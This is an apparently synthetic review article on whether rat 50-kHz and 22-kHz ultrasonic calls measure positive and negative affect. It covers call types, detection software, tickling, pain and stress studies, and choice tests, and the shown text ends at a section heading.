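# Rat ultrasonic calls as measures of positive and negative affect

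## The calls and what it means to read affect from them

Rats (*Rattus norvegicus*) call to one another in ultrasound, which is sound above about 20 kHz, the upper limit of human hearing. Rats can hear up to 65 to 80 kHz, depending on the strain (Wright, 2013, *Identification and pharmacological characterization of multiple call categories within the rich repertoire*). Adults make two main kinds of ultrasonic call. Short calls near 50 kHz mostly accompany play, mating and reward, and long calls near 22 kHz mostly accompany threat. Many researchers therefore treat the calls as a measure of affect, from which they infer whether an animal's state is good or bad. Laboratory models of psychiatric and neurological disease now rely on counts of these calls (Brudzynski, 2021, *Biological Functions of Rat Ultrasonic Vocalizations, Arousal Mechanisms, and Call Initiation*), so an error about what the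 calls mean would carry over into that work.

### How the calls came to be read as emotional

The zoologist John W. Anderson first reported rat ultrasound, in the journal *Science* in 1954. He described calls between 21.5 and 26.5 kHz that lasted from a thirtieth of a second to 2.5 seconds, some in time with the animal's breathing. Wright says that the rats called when Anderson pinched their tails, while *Ultrasonic vocalizations as a tool for research on emotion and motivation*, a page from the recording-equipment maker Avisoft, says that they called when isolated. Anderson suggested that rodents might find their way by ultrasonic echoes, as bats do, but the idea did not last. In 1955 another team ran blinded rats through a maze and picked up very little ultrasound. The rats probably used reflections of audible sounds such as sniffs and footsteps, according to Baker, Mulligan and Murphy's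 1991 review of the early literature, *Ultrasonic Vocalizations by Adult Rats (Rattus norvegicus)*.

Systematic work on adult rats began with Gillian Sewell, who later published as Gillian Sales. In 1967 she described pulses of 30 to 60 milliseconds at about 50 kHz, which rats made during handling, fighting and mating. She suggested that the short calls signalled aggression and the long, low ones submission. Later experimenters tested this by surgically silencing one rat in a fighting pair. The intruder, the rat under attack, made almost all of the short calls as well as the long ones, so the short calls were very unlikely to be threats from the attacker.

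Barfield and Geyer reported in 1972 that male rats make the long 22-kHz call for minutes on end after ejaculation, although nothing about that period is obviously unpleasant. They proposed that mated and defeated males share a motive to avoid contact. Two years later R. W. Bell argued that there were not enough data to assign the calls specific meanings, and that it was simpler to say that calls reflect arousal and produce it in the rats that hear them. Meanwhile, pharmacologists were giving rats electric shocks, counting the 22-kHz calls that followed, and taking a drop in the count as evidence that a drug relieved anxiety. Baker and colleagues criticized this practice in 1991 because they could find no published report that linked the rate or length of the calls to how aversive the stimulus was.

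The positive interpretation of the 50-kHz call came last. Between 1998 and 2000, Knutson, Burgdorf and Panksepp published recordings of the call during rough-and-tumble play and during tickling, in which an experimenter's hand imitates such play by touching the rat's nape and pinning it on its back. They also found the call when rats were waiting for food or for rewarding brain stimulation. They argued from these findings that the call reflects positive affect, and Panksepp and Burgdorf likened it to human laughter. The state of the field helps explain the timing. Brudzynski and Burgdorf (2021), in *Recent Studies of Rat Ultrasonic Vocalizations*, recall that critics had long held up work on animal emotion by objecting that animals cannot report what they feel, and that affective neuroscience became an established discipline only in the 1990s.

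Brudzynski now defends a very strong form of this reading. He holds that every rat call expresses one of two mutually exclusive kinds of emotional arousal, aversive in 22-kHz calls and appetitive in 50-kHz calls. If this held without exception, we could tell a rat's good moments from its bad ones just by recording its calls.

### The types of call

Rat pups separated from the nest make calls of about 40 kHz, which prompt the mother to search for them and carry them back. These calls disappear by about three weeks of age. Juvenile and adult rats make the other two types, both in the larynx.

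A typical **22-kHz call** is a long, steady whistle. Its pitch lies between 18 and 32 kHz and drifts by only a few kilohertz within the call. The call is loud (80 to 85 decibels) and lasts about 0.3 to 3 seconds, and rats usually make it in series.

A call's length matters as much as its pitch. *Response Calls Evoked by Playback of Natural 50-kHz Ultrasonic Vocalizations in Rats* describes a division of the 22-kHz band into short and long calls at 300 milliseconds, and the experiments in *Adult rat ultrasonic vocalizations and reward* show why this division is useful. Twelve rats, in sessions with saline, cocaine or amphetamine, made 1,227 calls in the 22-kHz band. All but five of these lasted less than 100 milliseconds, and a single rat made well over half of them. Sorting the recordings by pitch alone would have counted more than a thousand alarm calls, even though almost none of the calls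 were long.

A **50-kHz call** is short, usually 10 to 150 milliseconds, and is named for the middle of its range, which runs from about 35 to 80 kHz. Long calls near 44 kHz fit neither type. Some 50-kHz calls are flat, with a nearly constant pitch, while in frequency-modulated (FM) calls the pitch jumps or sweeps. FM calls include step calls, where the pitch jumps to another level, and trills, where it swings rapidly up and down and forms a zigzag when plotted against time.

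The field has no consensus on call subtypes, according to *Biological and Acoustic Sex Differences in Rat Ultrasonic Vocalization*. Wright, Gourdon and Clarke (2010) sorted more than 20,000 calls from adult rats into 14 categories by shape. They also found that individual rats differ markedly and stably in their mix of subtypes, which is a reason to compare each rat with itself rather than with other rats. Scott, Speers and Bilkey (2024), in *Utilizing synthetic training data for the supervised classification of rat ultrasonic vocalizations*, mention one scheme with three types (flat, step and trill) and another with two (flat and FM). Takahashi, Kashino and Hironaka (2010), in *Structure of Rat Ultrasonic Vocalizations and Its Relevance to Behavior*, recorded pairs of rats in ordinary housing and found that calls clustered around 25, 40 and 60 kHz, which roughly matched fighting, feeding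 and moving about. Scott and colleagues note that it is also unknown whether rats themselves distinguish all these categories.

The choice of scheme matters when reading affect from calls because flat calls are less closely tied to reward than trills. Brudzynski regards flat calls as contact calls, which rats use to keep in touch with familiar companions, and Paul and Mendl (2025), in *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions*, note that rats also make them in hostile encounters. A total that pools flat calls with trills can therefore rise for reasons unrelated to pleasure.

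### Recording and counting

For decades most laboratories listened with a heterodyne receiver, or "bat detector", which turns a narrow band of ultrasound into audible sound. It was cheap, but it picked up only the band to which the experimenter had tuned it, often 45 to 55 kHz, and it lost the shape of the call. Baker and colleagues thought that researchers had missed much of the animals' vocal behaviour as a result. Laboratories now record the full signal with an ultrasonic microphone, commonly at 250,000 samples per second, and convert it into a spectrogram, a plot of pitch against time. A trained person then marks each call on the spectrogram and names its type. When two rats share a cage, it is also hard to tell which one called, a problem that misled early researchers who studied fighting.

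Marking calls by hand is slow, so software now does much of it. Scott and colleagues compared DeepSqueak and VocalMat, two programs that use neural networks, with a trained human scorer on two ten-minute recordings, one noisy and one quiet.

| Recording | Program | Detections | Real calls | False alarms | Missed calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | DeepSqueak | 1,470 | 78 | 1,392 | 33 |
| Noisy | VocalMat | 139 | 124 | 15 | 6 |
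| Quiet | DeepSqueak | 201 | 175 | 26 | 13 |
| Quiet | VocalMat | 138 | 133 | 5 | 6 |

In the noisy recording, only 5% of DeepSqueak's detections were real calls, compared with 89% of VocalMat's. In the quiet recording, the figures were 87% and 96%. The share of real calls that each program caught is only approximate, because the counts are inconsistent. Real calls found plus real calls missed should give the same total for both programs on the same recording, but the totals were 111 and 130 for the noisy recording and 188 and 139 for the quiet one. Two recordings and one scorer are also weak evidence for ranking the software.

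False alarms may be more common in some conditions than in others, which would make them a more serious problem. Anderson had already noticed that the snuffling of rats as they move around a cage has components up to 80 kHz. A program that mistakes this noise for calls will count more calls from an active rat than from a still one, so a drug or game that only makes rats more active could appear to make them happier.

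Naming the subtypes is harder than finding the calls. Scott and colleagues trained both programs on 498 hand-labelled calls, using a simplified version of the 14 categories. DeepSqueak matched the human label 33% of the time and VocalMat 56%. After much more training, VocalMat reached 71% on new recordings, and 83% after the team added artificial examples made by distorting pictures of real calls. By their description, an observer marked each of the program's labels right or wrong, and a person who sees a label first may be more likely to accept it.

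*A Reliable and Efficient Detection Pipeline for Rodent Ultrasonic Vocalizations* (Anis, Kellis and colleagues, 2025) presents ContourUSV, a more recent detector that doesn't use neural networks. It cleans the spectrogram and draws outlines around whatever stands out from the background. It was tested on recordings of 27 male rats that were learning to fear a tone paired with foot shock, and its results were compared with manual scoring moment by moment. Human scorers agreed with 86% of the time that ContourUSV marked as calling, and it detected 76% of the calling that they had marked. DeepSqueak detected 97%, but only 23% of what it marked was correct. ContourUSV's design suits long distress calls. On a separate set of rat recordings from both pleasant and distressing situations, an older program called USVSEG did better, with 95% of its marks correct and 90% of the calling detected. ContourUSV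 scored 84% on both measures. Laboratories that want to compare 50-kHz and 22-kHz calls would do well to check their software by hand on each type separately.

### Valence and arousal

Even if the calls are counted perfectly, we still have to say what the counts should measure. Researchers on emotion describe affective states along two dimensions. Valence is how good or bad a state is, and arousal is how activated the animal is. Play and flight are both high in arousal but differ in valence, while safe rest is positive and low in arousal. To define valence without relying on verbal reports, Paul and Mendl define a reward as anything an animal will make an effort to get, and a punisher as anything it will make an effort to escape. For them, a positive state arises when a reward arrives or a punisher stays away, and a negative state arises when a punisher arrives or a reward fails to come.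 A cue that predicts one of these outcomes has the same kind of effect as the outcome itself.

This definition leaves open whether the rat consciously feels anything. Paul and Mendl use "affect" for states that resemble human emotions and that an animal may or may not experience, and reserve "feelings" for conscious experience. Panksepp believed that many animals do experience such states. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux prefers to use the term "survival circuits" and to avoid the word "emotion" for nonhuman animals. A call could be a reliable sign of valence on either view, so showing that it is one would not settle their dispute.

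Bell's old suggestion about arousal is a more immediate problem for reading affect from the calls. Paul and Mendl report that, across mammals, arousal fairly consistently changes how often an animal calls and how high and varied the pitch is. They find few vocal signs of valence that hold across species, although individual species do have their own. Comparing a rat's calls during play and quiet rest therefore proves little about valence, since the two situations also differ in arousal. It is more informative to compare a pleasant and an unpleasant situation that excite the animal equally. *Anticipatory 50-kHz Precontact Ultrasonic Vocalizations and Sexual Motivation* links 50-kHz calls to states of high arousal, including fighting.

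### Validating a measure without self-report

Researchers usually check a measure of emotion in people by asking them how they feel and seeing whether the answers match the measure. These reports can be wrong, but they provide a standard. Rats can't report their feelings, so it is easy to reason in a circle, inferring that play is pleasant because rats make 50-kHz calls during it, then using play as evidence that the calls express pleasure.

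The solution is to establish whether a situation is positive or negative for the animal on other grounds before looking at the calls. Paul and Mendl describe several ways to do this. Researchers can assume that events which helped a species' ancestors survive and breed feel good and that dangerous ones feel bad, or that a drug which lifts human mood does the same for a rat. They can also test what the animal chooses or works for. The assumptions can fail. A long fast that would distress a person may not trouble a male emperor penguin, which fasts every year, and some drugs act differently in different species. Behavioural choice depends least on guesses from human experience, so it deserves the most weight here.

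Every method can go wrong, so the case for a measure has to rest on convergent evidence, meaning agreement between methods that would fail for different reasons. If rats make a certain call both in situations they will work to reach and after receiving drugs they seek out, no single mistaken assumption explains both findings. Ten studies of rats at play would not provide this kind of support, because all ten would assume that play is pleasant.

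Even a well-supported link may be too loose to use on a particular animal. Two quantities describe how tight it is. The sensitivity of a call as a sign of positive affect is the proportion of positive episodes in which the rat makes it. Its specificity is the proportion of other episodes in which the rat does not make it. With low sensitivity, silence means little; with low specificity, the call itself means little. (Engineers use the same words for how well a program finds calls in a recording, and a program can do that almost perfectly while the calls say nothing about affect.)

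Suppose a hypothetical call has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and an observer watches a rat for 100 short periods. If 50 of the periods are positive, the rat calls in 40 of them and in 5 of the others, so a call correctly indicates a positive state 40 times out of 45, or 89% of the time. If only 10 are positive, the rat calls in 8 of them and in 9 of the other 90, so a call correctly indicates a positive state only 8 times out of 17, or 47% of the time. The same measure might therefore work well in a playroom but mislead in a barren cage, where positive states are probably rarer.

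Unlike heart rate, calls are signals, and evolution may have shaped them for their effect on other rats rather than to reflect the caller's state accurately. Paul and Mendl raise this possibility for animal expressions in general. A contented rat might, for example, stay quiet when there are no other rats to call to.

Four kinds of evidence bear on whether the calls reflect affect. Researchers can observe which situations go with which call, but not whether the rats value those situations. Choice tests can show whether a rat calls more for things it prefers or works harder to get. Experimenters can intervene on the brain with drugs, electric current or lesions to test whether the systems that produce reward or fear also drive the calls. Playback of recorded calls can show how a call affects the rat that hears it, which is direct evidence about communication but only indirect evidence about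 the caller.

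## Observation: the situations in which rats make each call

In their 1998 recordings of play, Knutson, Burgdorf and Panksepp found that juvenile rats make 50-kHz calls both while they wrestle and when they are about to play. The calls made before any contact cannot be a by-product of the exertion of wrestling, though calls made during it might be, if one animal presses the breath out of another.

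### Tickling

When two rats wrestle, the experimenter cannot easily tell which one is calling and cannot control how much play each gets. Tickling avoids both problems by replacing the second rat with a human hand.

A standard tickling session lasts two minutes. In the version used in *Extracellular Dopamine Levels in Nucleus Accumbens after Chronic Stress in Rats*, the experimenter carries a rat aged 22 to 35 days to a separate room, puts it in a small bare cage and gives it 15 seconds to settle. The experimenter then tickles it with one hand for 15 seconds, moving the fingers quickly over its back and scruff, flipping it over, tickling its belly and letting it go after a few seconds. A 15-second pause follows. After four rounds, the experimenter returns the rat to its home cage and wipes the test cage clean for the next animal. Laboratories usually repeat the session over several days.

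*Laughing Rats?* (Panksepp and Burgdorf, 2010), a reprint of a 1999 chapter, describes the first of these experiments. *Nature* had rejected them in 1997, after one reviewer called the work "an interesting idea accompanied by some rather bad experiments". The main experiment compared tickling on different parts of the body in 31 young rats. Tickling the whole body, with repeated pinning, drew the most calls, followed by tickling the front half of the back and then the rear half. Young rats aim their play at the front of a partner's body, so we would expect this order if they treated the hand as a playmate. Before puberty, rats that pounced more often on another rat's back in play also called more when tickled the next day (correlations of 0.47 to 0.50), but this link had disappeared two weeks later. In a separate comparison, six 17-day-old males averaged 48 calls per 15 seconds of tickling,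 while six males aged seven to nine months averaged 15.

The rats also learned to expect tickling. An experimenter followed each rat around the cage with a coffee-scented hand, touched it gently for 15 seconds and then tickled it. Within the first session, the rats called more and more at the hand itself. A comparison group experienced the hand and the tickling 15 seconds apart. These rats showed no clear learning curve but still called more at the hand than rats that had never been tickled. Only part of the increase was therefore learned anticipation, and the rest was a general rise in responsiveness.

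The same researchers tried to reduce calling in ten rats that were already familiar with tickling. Bright light reduced it, and cat fur mixed into the bedding reduced it even more. These results are some evidence that the calls do not reflect arousal alone. If they did, they should have become more frequent, because the smell of a cat presumably arouses a rat at least as much as a dim, quiet cage does. However, a rat that smells a cat also has good reason to keep quiet, so we cannot tell from its silence alone how it feels.

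Panksepp and Burgdorf also tested whether rats would come to the hand. They put 21 young rats one at a time in a corner of a box, with a hand in the opposite corner, and tickled each rat when it came close. The average approach time fell from 19 seconds on the first trial to 7 seconds on the fifth. They describe no comparison group that approached a hand and was not tickled, which weakens the evidence, because rats may move faster as they get used to a box.

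In all these experiments, the person counting the calls did not know which condition each rat was in, which is a strength. But that person listened through a bat detector, so the totals combine flat calls and trills.

### How well the tickling results hold up

In *Rat tickling*, LaFollette, O'Haire and colleagues (2017) reviewed every peer-reviewed tickling study they could find up to August 2016, a total of 56 experiments in 32 articles. Only 22 experiments compared tickling with another treatment. Sixteen of those counted 50-kHz calls, and in 15 the tickled rats made more. In the exception, the experimenters tickled the rats right after injecting them.

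Of the six controlled experiments that counted 22-kHz calls, two found fewer in tickled rats, three found no difference and one found more. The increase appeared only in rats first tickled as adults, and these rats had also received injections. Both experiments that found fewer calls compared tickling with light touch, which LaFollette and colleagues describe as aversive to rats. Light touch could therefore have increased 22-kHz calls while tickling had no effect on them. A still hand is a fairer comparison. *Association between Novel Object Recognition/Spontaneous Alternation Behavior and Emission of Ultrasonic Vocalizations* used one and found that five days of tickling increased 50-kHz calls but not 22-kHz calls.

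Technique also matters. A looser method, in which the experimenter also chases the rat, lets it chase the hand and holds it while tickling its stomach, produced an average of 227 22-kHz calls, while the standard method typically produces ten or fewer per minute of tickling. The 227 is a total rather than a rate, and the review does not give the period it covers. In the study that introduced the looser method, rats got about seven minutes of actual tickling a day for three days. The 227 calls would come to about 32 a minute if they were all from one day, but only about 11 a minute, close to the standard method's rate, if they were from all three.

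Much of this research was poorly protected against bias. For 24 of the 56 experiments, the researchers did not report assigning rats to treatments at random, and only half the experiments used scorers who did not know the treatment. LaFollette and colleagues warn that the effects may be overestimated. This is a bigger worry for smaller effects, such as whether tickling makes rats less anxious afterwards, than for the basic finding on 50-kHz calls. Rats left in a new, bare cage in *Association between Novel Object Recognition* averaged 0.23 such calls in five minutes, and careless scoring is unlikely to turn so few into the dozens per 15 seconds that Panksepp and Burgdorf counted.

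The rats in these studies were also a narrow sample. More than two thirds of the experiments used juveniles, more than half used only males, and more than half housed the rats alone. Solitary housing may matter most. In seven of the eight experiments that looked at housing, solitary rats responded more positively to tickling than group-housed ones, and in one learning task the group-housed rats learned to avoid being tickled. The eighth found no difference in calls, but its experimenters tickled the group-housed rats in their home cage alongside their cage mates. All eight experiments came from the same laboratory. Even so, they suggest that much of what we know about tickling comes from young rats that lacked company, and that rats with companions may like it less.

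### Mating, fighting and food

In *Ultrasonic vocalizations of rats (Rattus norvegicus) during mating, play, and aggression*, Burgdorf, Kroes and colleagues (2008) recorded rats while they mated, fought, played with each other and played with a human hand, and counted each type of call separately. FM calls were associated with appetitive behaviour (behaviour directed at getting something) in mating, play and aggression, and with how rewarding these encounters were. Flat 50-kHz calls were unrelated to either, and 22-kHz calls were associated with withdrawal. LaFollette and colleagues report that, in the same study, only FM calls differed between rats that called a lot when tickled and rats that called little.

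This is better evidence against the arousal explanation than a comparison between play and rest. A rat that advances in a fight and a rat that backs away are both highly aroused, yet the two behaviours are associated with different calls. The results also help explain the early work on fighting, in which the rat under attack made most of the short calls. If many of those were flat calls, they are not evidence that being attacked feels good. But the 2008 findings are correlations, and the researchers decided which behaviours counted as appetitive. A rat that advances in a fight is trying to achieve something, but it may not be enjoying itself.

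Rats often make 50-kHz calls before and during mating, but males make long 22-kHz calls after ejaculation, which is hard to fit with the simple scheme of 50-kHz calls as positive and 22-kHz calls as negative. Food is a much weaker trigger of 50-kHz calls than mating. Burgdorf, Brudzynski and Moskal (2020), in *Using rat ultrasonic vocalization to study the neurobiology of emotion*, say that rats waiting for food make these calls only at modest rates, and only under very specific conditions. They explain this by separating emotions, which they think are mostly social, from sensory pleasures such as eating, which they assign to a different brain system. A simpler possibility is that the calls are signals to other rats, and a rat about to eat has little reason to send one. Under either explanation, 50-kHz calls have low sensitivity as a measure of positive affect outside social situations.

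### Whether the calls are laughter

Panksepp and Burgdorf went beyond calling the sounds a sign of pleasure and reached the "provisional conclusion" that rats laugh. By 2003, in *"Laughing" rats and the evolutionary antecedents of human joy?*, they had a dozen reasons for what they now called a working hypothesis, that the calls reflect a kind of positive affect that may share an evolutionary origin with the joy of children laughing at play. Several of these reasons were parallels between rats and children that came from the tickling experiments. Both are more ticklish on some parts of the body, quickly learn to respond before the tickling starts (a child who has been tickled a few times will laugh at a wiggling finger), and respond mostly in play. Some rats, like some people, are consistently more ticklish than others. In three experiments, researchers have bred separate lines of rats that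 call a lot or a little when tickled.

They did not claim that rats have a sense of humour, and they named the main alternative explanations themselves. The calls might be a signal for friendly contact found only in rodents, or rats and people might have evolved similar responses independently, in which case rat calls would reveal little about human joy. They also pointed out that some neurological patients laugh by reflex and find it distressing, so the movements of laughter can occur without mirth. They therefore thought that the calls rats learn to make before tickling were probably a better guide to pleasure than the calls made during it.

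According to LaFollette and colleagues, critics have called the term "tickling" unscientific, and the procedure may not resemble one person tickling another, because it copies the way rats play. Some researchers prefer "heterospecific play", meaning play between species.

The most important objection for measuring affect is that, even if the calls were laughter in the fullest sense, they would not prove that a tickled rat is enjoying itself. People can find tickling pleasant or unpleasant, and Hinchcliffe, Mendl and Robinson (2020), in *Rat 50 kHz calls reflect graded tickling-induced positive emotion*, point out that neither laughter nor the Duchenne smile, an established sign of real pleasure, shows which it is. Evidence that rats enjoy tickling therefore has to come from rats themselves.

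### Predators, shock and defeat

Researchers have recorded 22-kHz calls in many bad situations. *Ultrasonic Communication in Rats* lists predators, foot shock, fights between males, drug withdrawal, handling and social isolation. Most of these involve an outside threat, most clearly predators. In 1991, Blanchard and colleagues reported that laboratory rats living in a burrow system made 22-kHz calls, which the researchers called alarm cries, when presented with a predator. Panksepp and Burgdorf found that cat smell suppressed 50-kHz calls in young rats, and they note that it can set off 22-kHz calls in adults.

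Experimenters have relied heavily on foot shock to elicit 22-kHz calls, as it is easier to control than a cat. A puff of air to the nape also produces many of these calls without injuring the rat, so they do not depend on tissue damage. Jirkof, Rudeck and Lewejohann (2019), in *Assessing Affective State in Laboratory Rodents to Promote Animal Welfare*, cite the calls as evidence that killing rats by gradually filling a chamber with carbon dioxide harms their welfare.

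Brudzynski and Burgdorf describe work from Adam Hamed's laboratory in which one rat watched others receive foot shocks. The calls depended on whether the rats had been shocked before and whether a sound warned them of each shock. Warned rats made short 22-kHz calls of under 100 milliseconds as well as the typical long ones. When the watching rat had never been shocked, recordings from warned pairs also contained 50-kHz calls, which may have helped the rats calm each other. Treating every 50-kHz call as a sign of positive affect would therefore mean scoring parts of a shock session as positive. Male rats that go through prolonged fear conditioning, in which a cue comes to predict shock, also make long calls near 44 kHz.

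In fights, 22-kHz calls come mainly from the loser. In their 2008 recordings, Burgdorf and colleagues linked these calls to withdrawal during mating and play as well as aggression. They add that rats make some 22-kHz calls when expected food fails to arrive, a situation that poses no danger but is negative by Paul and Mendl's definition. Rats call at modest rates when this happens, however, so the absence of 22-kHz calls is poor evidence that a rat is not disappointed.

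### Pain

If 22-kHz calls are mainly alarm signals, a rat could be in severe pain from an internal injury without making any, because the injury poses no danger to other rats.

Calls increase most clearly when someone hurts the rat during the recording. In *Hmgb1 Silencing in the Amygdala Inhibits Pain-Related Behaviors in a Rat Model*, the experimenter squeezes a rat's hind paw with forceps for ten seconds and then measures how long it vocalizes over one minute, both audibly and at around 25 kHz. A force of 500 grams over six square millimetres is normally painful and 100 grams is normally harmless, but rats with a damaged nerve, which makes the paw oversensitive, vocalize even at 100 grams. *Fear Extinction-Based Inter-Individual and Sex Differences in Pain-Related Vocalizations and Anxiety-like Behaviors* applies the same method to arthritic knees. In both cases, a person squeezes a sore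 limb while the rat is lightly restrained, so pain and threat occur together.

The results are far less consistent when nobody touches the animal. Researchers often inject formalin, an irritant, and record the rat's calls. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *What do ultrasound vocalizations really mean in rats with different origins*, cite three earlier reports in which 22-kHz calls increased after formalin and three in which they did not change. In *Characterization of rat ultrasonic vocalization in the orofacial formalin test*, Barroso, Araya and colleagues (2019) injected formalin into the face. When unfamiliar rats were present, the injected rats showed less pain behaviour, but their calling did not change. The researchers still suggest that calls could be an additional measure of the emotional side of facial pain.

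Yu and colleagues tried to settle the question by recording male rats with five kinds of pain. They recorded each rat alone for 30 minutes, with eight rats in each group.

| Cause of pain | Time of recording | Rats making long 22-kHz calls | All 22-kHz calls, compared with healthy rats | 50-kHz calls, compared with healthy rats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bee venom in the paw | At once | 0 of 8 | Fewer | Fewer |
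| Formalin in the paw | At once | 0 of 8 | Fewer | Fewer |
| Acetic acid in the abdomen | At once | 1 of 8 | Fewer | Fewer |
| Inflammation of the paw | After 30 minutes | 1 of 8 | Fewer | Fewer |
| Inflammation of the paw | After 24 hours | 1 of 8 | Fewer | Fewer |
| Cut nerves in the leg | After 14 days | 1 of 8 | Fewer | Fewer |
| Cut nerves in the leg | After 30 days | 1 of 8 | Fewer | About the same |

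Only 5 of these 56 rats made any long 22-kHz calls, so as a sign of pain, such a call would have a sensitivity of 9%. None of the healthy rats made one. A long 22-kHz call from a solitary rat may therefore be evidence of pain, but its absence is almost no evidence either way.

The drop in the other calls is harder to interpret. Numbing the paw with lidocaine restored calling in the rats with bee venom or inflammation, and amitriptyline and gabapentin, two drugs for nerve pain, did the same after nerve injury. Pain therefore very probably caused the drop. But healthy rats sitting alone made short sounds in the 22-kHz band about as often as 50-kHz calls, which is odd if the short sounds are a sign of distress. Yu and colleagues conclude that short 22-kHz calls should not count as aversive calls. Their detector also counted sounds by loudness and frequency band, so it may have included the noise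 of rats moving about. Healthy rats produced most sounds in the first five minutes, when a rat usually explores a new place, and a rat in pain moves less. In that case, painkillers would restore the count by getting the rats moving again.

Jirkof and colleagues conclude that rats make ultrasonic calls in acute pain, but using the calls to measure chronic pain is, in their view, controversial. One approach to chronic pain is to give the rat a standard stimulus and see which call it makes. In *Rat ultrasonic vocalizations as a measure of the emotional component*, Burgdorf, Ghoreishi-Haack and colleagues (2019) tickled rats that had chronic pain. The rats made 22-kHz calls, whereas healthy young rats make 50-kHz calls when tickled.

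### Tickling rats under stress

Chronic stress has a similar effect. In *Rough-and-tumble play induces resilience to stress in rats*, Burgdorf, Kroes and Moskal (2017) exposed young adult males to two stressors a day for three weeks, from a set of nine that included cold, tilted cages, strobe lights and nights without food or water. Every third day, they tickled some of the stressed rats for three minutes and gave the others light touch instead. A third group had no stressors. Each group had eight or nine rats. On day 23, an experimenter who didn't know which group each rat came from tickled all of them and recorded their calls during pauses in the tickling.

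The stressed rats that had received only light touch made fewer FM 50-kHz calls and more 22-kHz calls than the unstressed rats. They also ran more slowly towards the hand to be tickled. The balance between the two call types shifted, so a researcher judging a single rat should expect a mixture. The 2020 review describes a sharper contrast than the original results show, with unstressed rats making almost only 50-kHz calls and stressed rats making 22-kHz calls.

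This is some of the most useful evidence from observation because the 50-kHz call followed the state of the animal as well as the stimulus, as a measure of affect should. A mere reflex to being touched on the nape and turned over would probably have changed little after three weeks of bad nights. LaFollette and colleagues report a short-term version of the same effect. Rats tickled an hour after being restrained made fewer 50-kHz calls than usual, but rats tickled 23 hours after restraint called normally. A record that a rat was tickled is therefore not enough to show that the rat enjoyed it.

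A weakness of the 2017 experiment is that its comparison groups differed in handling as well as stress. Light touch is probably aversive, and by the paper's description the unstressed rats were only weighed and tested. The stressed rats that were lightly touched may therefore have called differently partly because they had learned to dislike the hand. The stressed rats that were tickled throughout made even more 50-kHz calls than the unstressed rats, which the paper treats as a sign that play protects against stress. But they had been tickled eight times before the test, and rats learn to call for tickling within a single session. A group of unstressed rats tickled as often would show how much of the effect was due to familiarity.

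### Deciding in advance what is pleasant

In nearly all of this work, the experimenter decided beforehand which situations were good or bad for the rat. It is hard to dispute that a cat or an electric shock is bad, but other guesses have been less reliable. Rats seem to dislike gentle stroking, though it sounds pleasant to a person. Some group-housed rats learned to avoid tickling, which had seemed to be a treat.

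Burgdorf and colleagues describe a newer, automated form of tickling in which a rotating rod forces group-housed rats to move about in the middle of their normal sleeping hours. The rats call for as long as the rod turns. Counting these calls cannot show whether the rats enjoy the rod or dislike being woken and pushed around, but letting them switch it on or off might.

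## Choice tests: whether calling tracks what a rat values

If rats given a switch kept the rod rotating, the rotation would count as a reward under Paul and Mendl's definition. If they turned it off, their calls would need an explanation other than pleasure. Self-stimulation experiments, in which a rat presses a lever to send current into its own brain, use the same logic.

Choice tests also show differences between rats. An experimenter who tickles 16 rats gives the experience the same label for all of them, although some may enjoy it and others may only put up with it. A choice test can rank the rats by how much they value tickling. If calls reflect positive affect, the rats that value tickling most should also call most.

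### Working for tickling and approaching the hand

Burgdorf and Panksepp (2001), in *Tickling induces reward in adolescent rats*, used three choice tests. The rats worked for tickling, came to prefer a place where they had been tickled (a conditioned place preference) and approached the hand that tickled them. Rats that called more reached the hand sooner. *Laughing Rats Are Optimistic* (Rygula, Pluta and Popik, 2012) reports that rats came more readily to a hand that had tickled them than to one that had only petted them. The 2001 approach experiment had no such comparison, but this one may overstate the appeal of tickling, since rats seem to dislike gentle stroking.

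Groups of rats that call more when tickled also tend to find tickling more rewarding. In *50-kHz chirping (laughter?) in response to conditioned and unconditioned tickle-induced reward* (2000), Panksepp and Burgdorf found that rats housed alone called more when tickled than group-housed rats and learned tasks faster when tickling was the reward. When the experimenters reversed the housing, the rats' calling gradually changed too, so a rat's rate of calling is not fixed for life. Adolescents likewise called much more than adults and formed a stronger place preference for tickling. LaFollette and colleagues list an experiment in which adults formed no such preference. But housing and age affect many other things, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than a link between each rat's calls and its own choices.

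Approach speed is also an imperfect measure of value, because it depends partly on how bold a rat is and how used it is to people. The adolescents in *Oxytocin facilitates human touch-induced play behavior in rats* avoided human hands on the first day of tickling and rarely called. They began to call by the fifth day and called more by the tenth. They may have come to enjoy tickling, or they may have lost their fear of hands. Hammond (2022), in *Methods of inducing and assessing positive experiences in juvenile male Wistar rats*, found no relationship between calling and approach when playing with single rats, but found one during pauses in play with pairs. *Adolescent tickling incorporating handling is associated with reduced stress- and fear-related behaviors*, from September 2026, still uses the time a rat takes to approach the hand as an index of how positive tickling is.

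### The affective bias test

In 2020, Hinchcliffe and colleagues used the affective bias test, which does not involve the hand. An animal's state when it finds a reward affects how much it later values the cue it learned to associate with that reward, and the test relies on this effect.

The experiment used 16 male rats. In two training sessions, the experimenter tickled each rat for 30 seconds and counted its 50-kHz calls, and the rat then dug in material A to find food. In two other sessions, the rat went through a control procedure without tickling and found food in a different material, B. Finally, the rat chose between A and B. Both materials had yielded the same reward, so the rat should have had no preference unless its state during training had made a difference. A rat's choice bias is how strongly it favoured A.

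The rats preferred the material they had learned about after tickling (t = 4.753, p = 0.0003). Rats that had called more on average tended to show a stronger preference (r = 0.89), and the number of calls in individual tickling sessions also correlated strongly with preference.

Boldness or general activity does not easily explain this result. The tickling was over by the time of the choice, and a rat that was merely more active would have had no reason to dig in A rather than B. Arousal alone is also a poor explanation, because the test detects negative states as well as positive ones. Rats become biased against material they learned about after an unpleasant experience, however arousing that experience was. The test still rests on some human judgement, because researchers validated it with drugs and events they had already classified as good or bad. But those judgements did not concern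 tickling or calls, and an error in them would be unlikely to make the rats that call most also show the strongest preference.

A week later, the same rats took a hand-approach test. Rats that had called more tended to reach the hand sooner, but the correlation was not statistically significant (r = -0.42, p = 0.11). The correlation between approach time and choice bias was not significant either (r = -0.47, p = 0.07). Hinchcliffe and colleagues conclude that hand approach did not reflect how positive the rats found tickling, and suggest that the measure may not be very sensitive.

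These results do not contradict Burgdorf and Panksepp's finding. With 16 animals, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.50 in either direction to reach significance. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation between calling and approach time runs from -0.76 to 0.10, so a fairly strong relationship is still possible. Calls followed choice bias more closely than approach speed did (p ≈ 0.01 by Williams's test, which compares two correlations from the same animals).

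### How much a correlation of 0.89 can support

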